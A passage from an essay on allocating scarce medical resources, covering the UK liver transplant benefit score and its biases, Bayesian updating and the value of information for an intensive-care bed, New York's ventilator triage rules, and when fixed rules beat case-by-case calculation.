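"Utility" is a confusing name here, because the measure includes years that the patient would have lived without the transplant. The NHS's "benefit" is closer to what act utilitarians want to maximise. The terms also vary between countries. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, which discusses allocation in Germany, uses "benefit" for good survival after the transplant, which the NHS calls "utility".

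The three goals give different answers in the bed case:

| Goal | What it compares | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Chance of survival without the bed | B (0.1 against 0.5) | B (0.1 against 0.5) |
| Utility | Expected years with the bed | A (8.0 against 7.2) | A (8.0 against 3.6) |
| Benefit | Expected gain | B (6.0 against 3.0) | A (3.0 against 2.4) |

Only the ranking by benefit can change when the test shows that the bed would help B less. Ranking by need leaves out how much treatment would help, and ranking by utility leaves out how well the patient would do without it. But nobody can observe benefit directly. Once a patient receives a liver, nobody can find out how long he would have lived without one, so the scheme has to predict each patient's survival both with and without a transplant, though at most one of these outcomes will happen. The British Liver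 Trust considers benefit the hardest of the three goals to check.

### How the scheme ranks patients

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, chose benefit as the basis for offering livers when it introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that each liver previously went to a transplant centre according to the donor's location, and centres chose among their own patients by estimated need. The new scheme offers a liver to a named patient anywhere in the country. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant gives the expected results as more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

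The scheme covers only livers from donors who have died from a brain injury. Livers from donors whose hearts stopped first still go to individual centres, where doctors choose the recipient. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed go ahead of everyone else. In its first two years, the scheme used its benefit score to offer 68% of the livers from brain-dead donors.

Patients must also qualify for the list. NHS England (2017) recommended giving livers to patients with at least a 50% chance of surviving five years after a transplant, and set no age limit. Doctors measure the severity of liver disease with UKELD, a score based on blood tests, and patients normally need a score of at least 49 to join the list.

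When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient from 28 variables, 21 about the patient and 7 about the donor. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant. Another predicts how long the patient would survive with this particular liver. The score is the second prediction minus the first. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. If that patient or the doctors decline, the offer goes to the patient with the next-highest score.

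Both predictions stop at five years. Each model produces a survival curve, which gives the probability that the patient is still alive at each point in time, and the area under the curve is the average time lived up to the cut-off:

Score = (area under the curve with the transplant, years 0 to 5) − (area under the curve without it, years 0 to 5)

About 85% of recipients are alive five years after a transplant. If the deaths were spread evenly over that time, the average recipient would live (1 + 0.85) ÷ 2 × 5, or about 4.6 of the five years. Nobody can score more than five years, or 1,826 days.

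The designers tested this score before adopting it. Allen and colleagues built the models from the national transplant registry, then simulated the allocation of livers among patients whose records they had not used to build them. They compared ranking patients by the waiting-list model alone, by the post-transplant model alone, and by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference gave the best results for deaths on the waiting list and for life-years.

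### What the five-year cap does

In official feedback in 2015, which Narayanan and colleagues quote, a patient group warned that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". A scheme that maximises life-years ought to favour these patients because they have more years to gain, but the cap meant that this one might not. The designers had chosen five years because data for that period were readily available and data for longer periods were not.

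A modelling study published in 2024 measured the effect, and Narayanan and colleagues take it as confirmation of a severe bias against younger patients. It used the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough for the list. The researchers combined the records with representative synthetic data, calculated the predictions, and compared age groups.

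| Median | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The scores differ slightly from the gaps between the two survival rows because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians.

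The two groups were equally ill by the earlier measure, but the older group's median score was almost twice as high. The groups' predicted survival differs by 598 days without a transplant but by only 26 days with one, because both groups are then close to the five-year ceiling. Nearly all of the older group's lead therefore comes from the waiting-list model. A younger patient loses points for being likely to survive longer without a transplant, and gets no credit for the decades they might live after one. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the scheme mostly measures need, although it was supposed to improve on the previous system by also modelling survival after the transplant.

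A cap does no harm if later years are much the same for everyone. In the bed case, a five-year cap would reduce Monday's gains to 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, and B would still get the bed. When patients are thirty years apart in age, the horizon can determine who gets the transplant. The next table uses the study's medians for the first five years and invented figures after that. With a transplant, the older patient lives an average of 3.5 more years between years 5 and 10, and the younger one 4.0. Between years 10 and 20, the older patient lives another 2.5 years and the younger one 6.0. Without a transplant, the older patient gains no time in either period, and the younger one gains half a year in each.

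| Horizon | Gain for the older patient, in years | Gain for the younger patient, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (from the study's medians) | 4.4 − 0.7 = 3.7 | 4.3 − 2.4 = 1.9 |
| 10 years (hypothetical) | 7.9 − 0.7 = 7.2 | 8.3 − 2.9 = 5.4 |
| 20 years (hypothetical) | 10.4 − 0.7 = 9.7 | 14.3 − 3.4 = 10.9 |

On these figures, the younger patient ranks higher only at the longest horizon. Raising the cap from five years to ten would narrow the relative gap but not change the ranking. Different assumptions would change the horizon at which the ranking reverses, so the table is not a forecast.

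Capping the benefit at five years amounts to assuming that nobody gains anything after that, which is certainly false. The designers' reason is understandable, since predictions get worse the further ahead they go, but ordinary life tables would have supported a rough estimate of the later gains, even without long follow-up of transplant patients. These gains are therefore unlike the unforeseeable long-run effects that trouble philosophers, where the evidence may favour neither option.

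Not all of the age difference is an error, however. If a 65-year-old would die much sooner without a transplant than a 35-year-old with the same blood results, that is a good reason to treat the older patient first. After the scheme began, livers moved from younger to older patients and mortality evened out across the age range, which suggests that older patients had been faring worse before. This change may be welcome to someone who counts lives, even if not to someone who counts life-years. The 2024 study warns, though, that biases in the waiting-list data might limit the accuracy of the predictions of survival without a transplant.

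Accounts also differ on how badly younger patients fare. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The modelling study found instead that many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to have a good chance of an offer, while some older patients could have a good chance with a UKELD below 49, which is too low to join the list. The American and Eurotransplant programmes, used for comparison in the study, did not prioritise by age.

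Narayanan and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between a target, the quantity a model predicts, and a construct, the thing people care about. Here the target is extra days of life within five years and the construct is extra life. The fault lay mainly in the scheme's output, but public discussion concentrated on its inputs, and anyone who checked only the 28 variables could easily have missed the problem. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data or adjusting the results towards an age distribution that society has agreed on. They also mention removing age from the formula, which they like less but think may be easier to defend to non-experts.

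They add that predictive software "bakes in a utilitarian worldview". This is partly right, since life-years are easier to program than, say, what patients deserve. But a utilitarian has as much reason as anyone to object to the cap, because it makes the software leave out most of the benefit a 30-year-old can get from a liver.

### The cancer fault

Patients with liver cancer were disadvantaged for a different reason. The waiting-list model predicted that they would live *longer* without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, and in the scheme's first three years patients with cancer rarely received a liver through it.

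The designers had used separate models for patients with and without cancer because the data came from separate sources. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. If so, the models could have described both groups accurately and still been wrong about how cancer affects a particular patient. They compare this to a model that predicted a lower risk of complications for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that stopped doing this because of the prediction would have put those patients in danger.

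The fault was hard to see because neither set of liver models looked wrong on its own. It appeared only when somebody ran data for similar patients through both. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022, intending to correct the bias. A few months later, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter in *The Lancet*, argued for more transparency.

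According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues defended the scheme in a reply in *The Lancet*, saying that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower priority for some of them, but it doesn't explain why a patient with cancer should have a longer predicted survival on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes an alternative that uses one model for patients with and without this form of liver cancer, so that a score means the same thing for both.

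### Interruptions and revisions

The scheme has also changed in ways that had little to do with how it defines benefit. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, an unexpected, untested change also entered the liver software. The organisation's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* explains that this altered the number of patients listed by name when the computer matched a liver. Staff removed the change eight days later.

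Allocation to named patients was deliberately suspended during the Covid pandemic. From 27 March to 9 July 2020, centres could give a liver to any of their suitable patients, not just the one the computer had named, and offers went to those in urgent need. Surgeons carried out 140 planned adult transplants in that time. Several centres closed temporarily the following winter, and centres took non-urgent patients off the active list for some months.

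On 23 May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant also revised the models for patients without cancer to give zero weight to whether someone was already in hospital. Being an inpatient was a statistically significant predictor of survival, but the organisation made the change after the scheme's monitoring committee and a group of liver advisers had discussed it.

### Whether the scheme has worked

The best evidence for the scheme is that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years. Allen and colleagues, several of whom helped to design or run the scheme, report this fall and also report that patients lived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after the transplant did not get worse. Narayanan and colleagues criticise the scheme but accept that it saved more lives than the system before it.

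The later figures are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill to stay on the waiting list within a year of joining it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Since then, the proportion has ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, the range was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. One-year survival after transplant has not changed significantly.

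These figures also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of national liver sharing, which the UK introduced at the same time, in 2018. Sharing would probably have helped very ill patients in poorly supplied regions under any sensible ranking. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that sharing and a better estimate of need account for much of the improvement.

Waiting-list deaths are an incomplete test of the scheme, because its stated aim was to gain life-years. It in effect ranks people by how soon they would die without a transplant, so it ought to reduce those deaths. But over patients' whole lives it might gain fewer life-years than a scheme that gave more livers to the young, and five-year figures can't show whether it does.

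### Quality of life and the review

The score gives no weight to quality of life. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (April 2025), seven patient organisations asked for that to change, for the calculation to be published clearly, and for the weight given to age to be reconsidered. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease usually diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties. One patient in the document had an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. Another, who received a liver at 27, had felt that life no longer seemed worth living and had made plans to end it.

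Here patients are asking for the quality weights that disabled people have reason to fear. Both positions make sense once the weights are applied to a patient's future with a transplant and her future without one. Suppose a patient would survive the next five years either way, at a quality of 0.9 with a transplant and 0.4 without. Her gain in survival is zero, so the present score would give her no priority. Her gain in QALYs is 5 × 0.9 − 5 × 0.4 = 2.5. Quality weighting helps patients whose suffering the transplant would end, but it counts against patients whose disability would remain, because each year they gain is given less weight. A system could reward the relief of suffering without penalising lasting disability, but only if its designers treated the two separately.

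NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme during 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response of 29 September to the review's draft report, gives an idea of what the committee proposed:

- a score based on need, with quality of life and more clinical facts added to UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- extra points for patients with certain diagnoses, and one system for cancer and other conditions
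- a way for patients to appeal, and a tool for calculating scores

The appeals and the calculator address a complaint reported in the *Financial Times* investigation. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that an algorithm would decide her place in the queue. She found that her doctors knew little about it and couldn't override it. When she asked the NHS to explain it, the NHS repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually worked out how age affected the score by using an online calculator built by a surgeon and his team.

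The move to need is the largest change in principle. The scheme would stop trying to predict how much each patient would gain from a particular liver, which it had never done very well, and would instead rank patients by need, which doctors can estimate more reliably. A utilitarian should have mixed feelings about this. In the bed case, ranking by need gives B the bed even after the test has shown that A would gain more from it. But a good estimate of need may lead to better results than a poor estimate of benefit, especially if the list already excludes patients who are unlikely to survive a transplant.

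Adding quality of life will also be difficult. In its response, PSC Support agrees with the draft that there are few validated ways to measure it in these patients. It also complains that scheme changes advisers had already agreed were still pending after more than five years.

In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas (2025) announced that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead putting it into practice. Rowe had co-written the letter criticising the scheme's implausible output. Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) were by then helping to evaluate and introduce any changes that the review required. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in 2026, still describes the old score as the method for placing livers with patients on the elective list.

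## Updating the advice as facts arrive

The test that moved the bed from B to A measured B's chance of survival only indirectly. Suppose, again for illustration, that people with B's illness are either responders or non-responders. With intensive care, responders survive with probability 0.9 and non-responders with probability 0.15. Without the bed, both have a 0.1 chance of survival. On Monday the probability that B is a responder is 0.6, so B's chance with the bed is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6.

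On Tuesday B's blood test comes back abnormal, a result six times as likely in non-responders as in responders. Suppose 60% of non-responders and 10% of responders get this result. Of 100 patients like B, 60 are responders, and 6 of them have an abnormal result. The other 40 are non-responders, and 24 of them have one. So 6 of the 30 patients with an abnormal result are responders, and the probability that B is a responder falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

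Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(E), the overall chance of an abnormal result, is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.3. The rule gives 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 0.2. B's chance with the bed is now 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3, which is why the bed went to A.

Odds make the arithmetic quicker. On Monday the odds that B is a responder are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Dividing by six gives 0.25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.2. The same method shows how strong a result has to be to change the recommendation. The tie occurs when B's chance is 0.35, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.27 that B is a responder. A result lowers the probability below 0.27 only if it is more than about 4.1 times as likely in non-responders as in responders. A result three times as likely in non-responders would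 lower B's chance only to 0.4, and B would keep the bed.

Multiplying odds also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the laboratory sends the result to the software and a nurse's note repeats it. If the program treats these as two independent findings, it divides the odds by 36 instead of 6, and B's chance with the bed comes out at 0.18. Separate factors are justified only if, among patients of the same kind, knowing one piece of evidence doesn't help predict the other.

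### Why the later figure is better

Monday's 0.6 and Tuesday's 0.3 were both correct on the evidence available each day, so why should the hospital prefer the second? The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson raised the general question in 1931, as *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes. If someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down, the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. If the card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, the probability is 1/5. Each figure is correct given the evidence it uses, yet the second seems better.

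I. J. Good showed in 1967 that deciding after seeing free evidence never has a lower expected utility than deciding without it. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in a note unpublished in his lifetime, and L. J. Savage proved it independently in 1954.

The bed case shows why this is true. Suppose a perfect test would reveal whether patient B is a responder or a non-responder. A responder would gain 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 life-years from the bed, and a non-responder would gain 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. Each cell below is the gain multiplied by the probability that B is that kind of patient.

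| | B is a responder (0.6) | B is a non-responder (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed to B | 5.76 | 0.24 | 6.0 |
| Bed to A | 1.80 | 1.20 | 3.0 |

Without the test, the hospital must pick a row, and the better row is worth 6.0. With it, the hospital can pick the better cell in each column, for a total of 5.76 + 1.20 = 6.96. The best cells can't add up to less than the best row, because the hospital could always ignore the result and take the cells of that row anyway. Good's proof is this argument for any number of options and results. If f(j, k) is the value of option j when the result is k, multiplied by the probability of that result, then

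Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The difference between the two sides is the value of information, which is how much learning a fact before choosing improves the expected result. Here it is 0.96 life-years.

No test can be worth more than a perfect one, and the blood test is worth much less. It changes the choice only if it comes back abnormal, which happens 30% of the time, and the change then gains 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6 life-years. Its value on Monday is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 life-years. It looks decisive on Tuesday only because the result is known by then.

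Even an accurate test doesn't help with a decision if none of its possible results would change the choice. If A's expected gain were 0.5 instead of 3.0, B should get the bed even as a non-responder, since B's expected gain would still be 0.6. Doctors might want the test for other reasons, such as choosing B's drugs. Software can check whether any result could change the choice before it asks for more data, which would spare staff a lot of unnecessary form-filling.

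### Whether to wait

Good's theorem covers only free evidence, and in an intensive-care unit time is rarely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats looking for evidence as one more action, worth taking only if deciding afterwards has a higher expected utility than deciding now. Suppose that waiting for the perfect test costs both patients the same share, d, of their expected gain. Waiting pays if

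6.96 × (1 − d) > 6.0

which requires d to be below about 13.8%. For the blood test, worth only 0.18, the limit is about 2.9%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that both patients lose the same share of the gain. If only B deteriorates, waiting for the perfect test is worthwhile until B has lost about 17% of the gain. If only A deteriorates, the limit is 80%, because A gets the bed only if B turns out to be a non-responder. A builder who enters a single figure for the harm of delay across the whole ward therefore leaves out which patient is deteriorating, which can decide whether to wait. The loss from delay is also harder to estimate than the benefit of the test, since doctors rarely see how the same patient would have done if treated a few hours earlier.

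### What the theorem assumes

Ahmed and Salow set out Good's premises in *Don't Look Now*. The observation must be free, meaning that it takes no money or time and loses the agent no opportunities. Making it must not affect anything the success of the options depends on. The agent must update by conditionalisation, so that the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability given what the agent has learned, and must then choose the option with the highest expected utility.

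In practice, the last premise can easily be false. The test's entire value of 0.96 comes from giving the bed to A when B is a non-responder. If the doctors would act on that result only half the time, the test is worth 0.48.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a choice between reading a crime novel and a biography, where you would enjoy the novel more. A free plot summary is available, but reading it would spoil the novel and leave you with the biography. The obvious reply, which seems right, is that the lost enjoyment counts against reading the summary, even though it is free. Similarly, if a biopsy would make a patient worse, that harm belongs in the calculation even if the hospital pays nothing for the test.

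Ahmed and Salow's own example is more troubling, because looking doesn't affect the clock. An unmarked clock has one hand and 60 possible positions, and a glance tells you the hand's position only to within one either side. Before looking, you may pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, the same for a bet on even, or buy neither. Each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so you should buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance rules out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. Likewise, if the hand is at an even position, you buy the bet on odd and lose. You can work this out beforehand, so you should refuse to look.

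This happens because you can get evidence from the glance without knowing exactly what that evidence is. If you knew that the glance had ruled out everything except 52 to 54, you could infer that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow accept that this description of perception is disputable, but their argument requires only that Good's theorem depends on rejecting it. Software is less prone to this problem than people are. Its evidence is exactly what is recorded, such as "abnormal" for a test result, and the builder can allow for test errors through the percentages in Bayes' rule. A doctor's impression that B looks a little better this morning is more like the glance at the clock.

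The theorem also requires precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible decision theories now available for them. A hospital that can only put B's chance between 0.3 and 0.6 can't rely on Good's theorem to guarantee that more evidence will help.

### Once B is in the bed

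So far, the bed has been free when the result arrived. Suppose instead that B was given the bed on Monday and the abnormal result comes on Tuesday. B would gain 2.4 life-years from staying and A would gain 3.0 from taking B's place, so the comparison favours giving the bed to A.

But taking B off intensive care may do harm that never starting it would have avoided, and the bed stands empty while staff prepare it. If these losses come to 1.0 life-year, moving is worth only 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, and B should stay. The nursing B has already received doesn't count, because nobody can get it back.

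The threshold for changing the recommendation therefore depends on who has the bed.

| Who has the bed | When the recommendation changes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | B's chance with the bed crosses 0.35 |
| B | B's chance falls below about 0.27, and the bed goes to A |
| A | B's chance rises above about 0.43, and the bed goes to B |

The bed stays where it is while B's chance is between 0.27 and 0.43. This gap stops small movements in the estimate from repeatedly reversing the advice, much as a thermostat's gap stops the heating from switching on and off every few minutes. Without it, if B's chance went from 0.36 to 0.34 and back, the bed would change hands each time to gain 0.12 life-years, and each move would lose 1.0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* warns that a series of decisions can serve a person's larger concerns very badly, and moving patients for such small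 differences would be an example.

Widening the gap just because steady advice looks more competent also harms patients. Suppose reassigning the bed from B to A still reduces the benefit by 1.0, but the software recommends it only when A's gain is at least 2.0 greater than B's. If B's remaining gain fell to 1.2, B would keep the bed, although reassigning it would yield 2.0 after that reduction.

Reversing a recommendation does less damage while the bed is still free, and some reversals are correct responses to new evidence. A builder can tell good reversals from bad ones by checking whether anyone could have predicted them. On Monday there is a 30% chance of an abnormal result, which would put B's survival chance at 0.3, and a 70% chance of a normal one, which would put it at about 0.73. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.6, the same as Monday's estimate. If the logs show that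 estimates tend to drop sharply after each new result and then recover, the program is overreacting, perhaps because it counts the same finding twice. If that error put B's survival chance at 0.18 instead of 0.3, B's gain from staying would appear to be only 0.96, and the software would recommend moving B even if the move itself caused a loss of 1.0. The correct gain is 2.4, which is enough for B to stay.

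### Keeping to the plan

The hospital could also put B in the bed at once, run the perfect test there, and give the bed to A if B is a non-responder. Suppose waiting reduces a patient's gain by 10% and switching patients loses 1.0 life-year.

| Plan | Expected gain in life-years |
|---|---|
| Bed to B, no test | 6.0 |
| Hold the bed until the test, then choose | 6.96 × 0.9 = 6.26 |
| Bed to B now, test, move if B is a non-responder | 5.76 + 0.4 × (2.7 − 1.0) = 6.44 |

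The third plan is best only if the hospital will move B when the time comes. If staff would refuse, the plan is worth 6.0, and the hospital should have held the bed.

According to Sarin and Wakker (1998), someone who maximises expected utility will make the later choices they planned at the start, as long as no one changes the values along the way. Other rules can break this link. For example, software might count harm in the next 24 hours three times as heavily as later harm. On Monday, moving B on Wednesday looks worthwhile for a non-responder, at 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 against 0.6 for staying. On Wednesday the harm of moving is immediate and counts as 3.0, so moving is worth 3.0 − 3.0 = 0 and the software recommends that B stay. The recommendation has changed even though Monday's plan already allowed for this result. By contrast, changing the recommendation because of an abnormal result is consistent,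 because a complete plan already includes what to do in that event.

Peter Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, argued from consistency to expected utility. According to an AI-written summary of the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Hammond called very good, he assumes that only consequences matter, and that what is acceptable at a choice point depends on the part of the decision tree still ahead, not on how the agent got there. He also assumes that the agent's rule covers every finite decision tree, and that small changes in the odds don't suddenly make an acceptable option unacceptable. Anyone who meets these conditions acts as if maximising expected utility.

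The first premise is less restrictive than it seems, because "consequences" can include anything that ought to affect the decision. If taking a bed away from B is worse than never having given it, a builder has to include that in the value of the outcome. Otherwise, an unexplained reluctance to take the bed away would appear on Wednesday and make the plan unreliable.

Hammond's later paper, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), recasts the idea in terms of regret. In an example borrowed from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Buying it would be a foreseeable mistake, and Hammond is concerned only with regret over mistakes of that kind. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical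 Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes software with a related check. For each possible outcome of an action, the program compares the arguments for and against having chosen that action, given the chances at the time.

Two objections to relying on Hammond's result have some force. The first is that people can keep to a plan because they adopted it, even when they would choose differently if they considered only the choice ahead. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice, and it conflicts with the premise that only the remaining part of the tree matters. The second, which a commenter raised under the forum summary, is that describing behaviour as if it followed a complete ranking doesn't show that anyone should have such a ranking when they compare their options. Consistency also doesn't show that the values are right, as with the hospital that favours its donors'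 relatives. But a system that predictably abandons its own plans is faulty by its own standards, whatever its values are, and a builder can look for that fault before any patient is involved.

### Reassessing patients on ventilators

Planners have had to decide in advance when a hospital should reconsider who has a scarce machine. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) aim to save the most lives in a severe influenza pandemic. They define survival as getting through the acute illness, regardless of how long the patient lives afterwards, so they count lives instead of life-years.

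Patients receive a ventilator for a trial period, and staff then check whether each patient should keep it. The checks use the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24 and rises as more organs fail. In *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed*, Walsh, Pradhan and colleagues (2022) filled some gaps in the schedule of checks and interpreted it as follows.

| Check | A patient becomes ineligible if the score |
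|---|---|
| Before ventilation | is above 11 |
| Day 2 | is above 11, has risen, or is unchanged at 8 to 11 |
| Day 5, then every 2 days | is above 7 or has not fallen |

About two-thirds of comparable guidelines used the same intervals. A fixed schedule spares exhausted staff from calculating at each bedside. But someone has to choose the days and cut-offs, and the ones New York used had never been validated.

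Walsh and colleagues applied these rules to the records of 884 COVID-19 patients at a New York hospital system in the spring of 2020. All of them had received a ventilator, so the researchers knew who had survived with one. Under the rules, 742 would have been refused a ventilator or lost it within 11 days, and 280 of those patients survived.

| Check | Patients assessed | Found ineligible | Of these, actually survived |
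|---|---|---|---|
| Before ventilation | 884 | 121 | 31 (26%) |
| Day 2 | 678 | 404 | 136 (34%) |
| Day 5 | 226 | 162 | 75 (46%) |
| Day 7 | 56 | 49 | 34 (69%) |

The rules became less accurate at identifying patients with poor prospects, and by day 7 most of the patients they would have removed went on to survive. This was partly because the rules treat any rise in the score as a bad sign. On day 2, 48% of patients with low but rising scores survived, compared with 19% of those with scores above 11, yet both groups became ineligible. The rules treated a small rise as strong evidence of a poor prognosis when it was only weak evidence.

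These figures don't show that the guidelines would have increased deaths overall. The simulation assumed that everyone without a ventilator died, and it did not model the patients who would have received the freed machines. We can make a rough comparison if we assume that each freed ventilator went to a new patient who had the whole group's survival rate of about 41%, could keep the machine for as long as necessary, and would die without it. Exchanging patients on day 2 would then save about 7 more lives per 100 exchanges, while exchanging them on day 7 would lose about 28. If new patients faced the same checks, their prospects would be much worse, since only 65 of the 884 both kept their ventilators and survived. But shorter stays would let hospitals treat more people with each machine, so the total number of survivors could rise or fall.

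The disease also mattered. Walsh and colleagues compare their results with an earlier simulation by Wunsch and colleagues, which covered 40,439 intensive-care patients from 2014 and 2015. On day 2, the rules made only 4.7% of those patients ineligible, compared with 59.7% of the patients with COVID-19. Half of the earlier patients needed a ventilator for less than two days, whereas the median for COVID-19 was more than ten days. Two days without improvement is therefore much less worrying in a patient with COVID-19. When Walsh and colleagues moved the first check from day 2 to day 5, simulated survival rose by 49.2%. That gain is for patients already on ventilators and has to be weighed against a longer wait for everybody else.

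The Task Force called its guidelines a living document and planned to collect data during a pandemic. This is probably the most useful part of the design for someone building software. The cut-offs are estimates too, and data from the first few hundred patients can help test them. Hospitals in New York could have learned within weeks that people with COVID-19 recover slowly, and scheduled the first check later.

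### Withdrawing and withholding

Powell, Christ and Birkhead report in *Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster* that the workgroup behind New York's original guidelines proposed both withholding and withdrawing ventilators. Withdrawing is more controversial. Doctors routinely stop treatment that no longer helps a patient or that the patient refuses, but under this proposal they would take a ventilator away for someone else's sake, from a patient who may still be benefiting and may want to continue.

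People who think this is worse than withholding can point out that the hospital has accepted B as a patient, that B and the family are relying on it, and that removing a ventilator seems closer to killing than failing to provide one. Doctors also worry about being sued or prosecuted. New York's guidelines were voluntary, and the Task Force recommended legislation to protect staff who followed them from civil and criminal liability.

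An act utilitarian sees no difference except in the consequences. Suppose the abnormal result reaches one hospital an hour before B gets the bed and another an hour after. If moving B has no bad effects, it is hard to see why that hour should decide whether A gets the bed. A rule against ever withdrawing a bed lets the order of arrival decide who gets it, and arriving first often depends on luck or on living near the hospital. In the three-plan example, the rule would also delay treatment for patients in B's position, whom it is meant to protect, because a hospital that would never move B does better to hold the bed empty until the test is done.

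Patients who know they could lose a ventilator may be frightened, and staff who have to remove one may suffer for it or quit. A utilitarian should count these harms against moving a ventilator. Someone who thinks B has acquired a claim to the bed will not find this enough, because on that view the claim does not depend on how many life-years it protects.

Whichever view a hospital takes, the software should show the medical harm of moving B separately from any extra weight given to B's claim. On Tuesday's figures, if moving B did no medical harm, an extra weight of just over 0.6 life-years would keep B in the bed.

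## When to follow a rule instead of calculating

So far, the software has compared the patients' gains again whenever a fact changed. Under New York's ventilator schedule, staff only had to apply fixed cut-offs. Act utilitarians can approve of such a rule if following it brings more well-being than calculating does. That depends largely on how often the people calculating get the right answer.

### The break-even point

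Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital often has one free bed and two patients, and that the stakes are always Monday's: 6.0 life-years if the bed goes to the right patient and 3.0 if it goes to the wrong one. A fixed rule, such as giving the bed to whoever is more likely to die without it, averages 5.1. If staff who calculate rank the patients correctly with probability p, they average

6.0 × p + 3.0 × (1 − p)

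which is 5.1 when p is 0.7. Staff who get the ranking right less than 70% of the time should therefore follow the rule. To average 5.1, the rule itself must pick the right patient 70% of the time, so when the stakes never vary, the better method is simply the one that is right more often.

Calculating also takes time. If patients lose some of the benefit while staff calculate, and the rule takes no time to apply, the calculation has to be more accurate to do as much good as the rule.

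| Share of the gain lost while staff calculate | Accuracy needed to match the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 15% | 100% |

Staff are more likely to choose the wrong patient by calculation when the patients' expected gains are close. An error of 0.1 in B's chance with the bed changes B's gain by 1.2 life-years. The ranking reverses on Monday if the estimate of this chance is more than 0.25 too low, and on Tuesday if it is more than 0.05 too high. If estimates are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.2, and staff know everything else exactly, they will choose the wrong patient about 11% of the time in cases like Monday's and about 40% of the time in cases like Tuesday's.

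But each mistake on Tuesday loses only 0.6 life-years, so counting mistakes is as misleading here as it was in the miners case. Suppose half of all cases are like Monday's and half like Tuesday's. Calculation is right in 90% of the Monday cases and 50% of the Tuesday cases, and a rule is right in 70% of both. Each method is right 70% of the time overall, but calculation averages 4.2 life-years and the rule 3.96, because calculation makes most of its mistakes where they do little harm.

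Bias is a bigger problem than scatter because it doesn't average out. A doctor who sat up all night with A's family may overrate A's chances every time. People who write a rule before they know who the patients are can't favour A, although they can still disadvantage a whole group, as the liver score did with younger patients.

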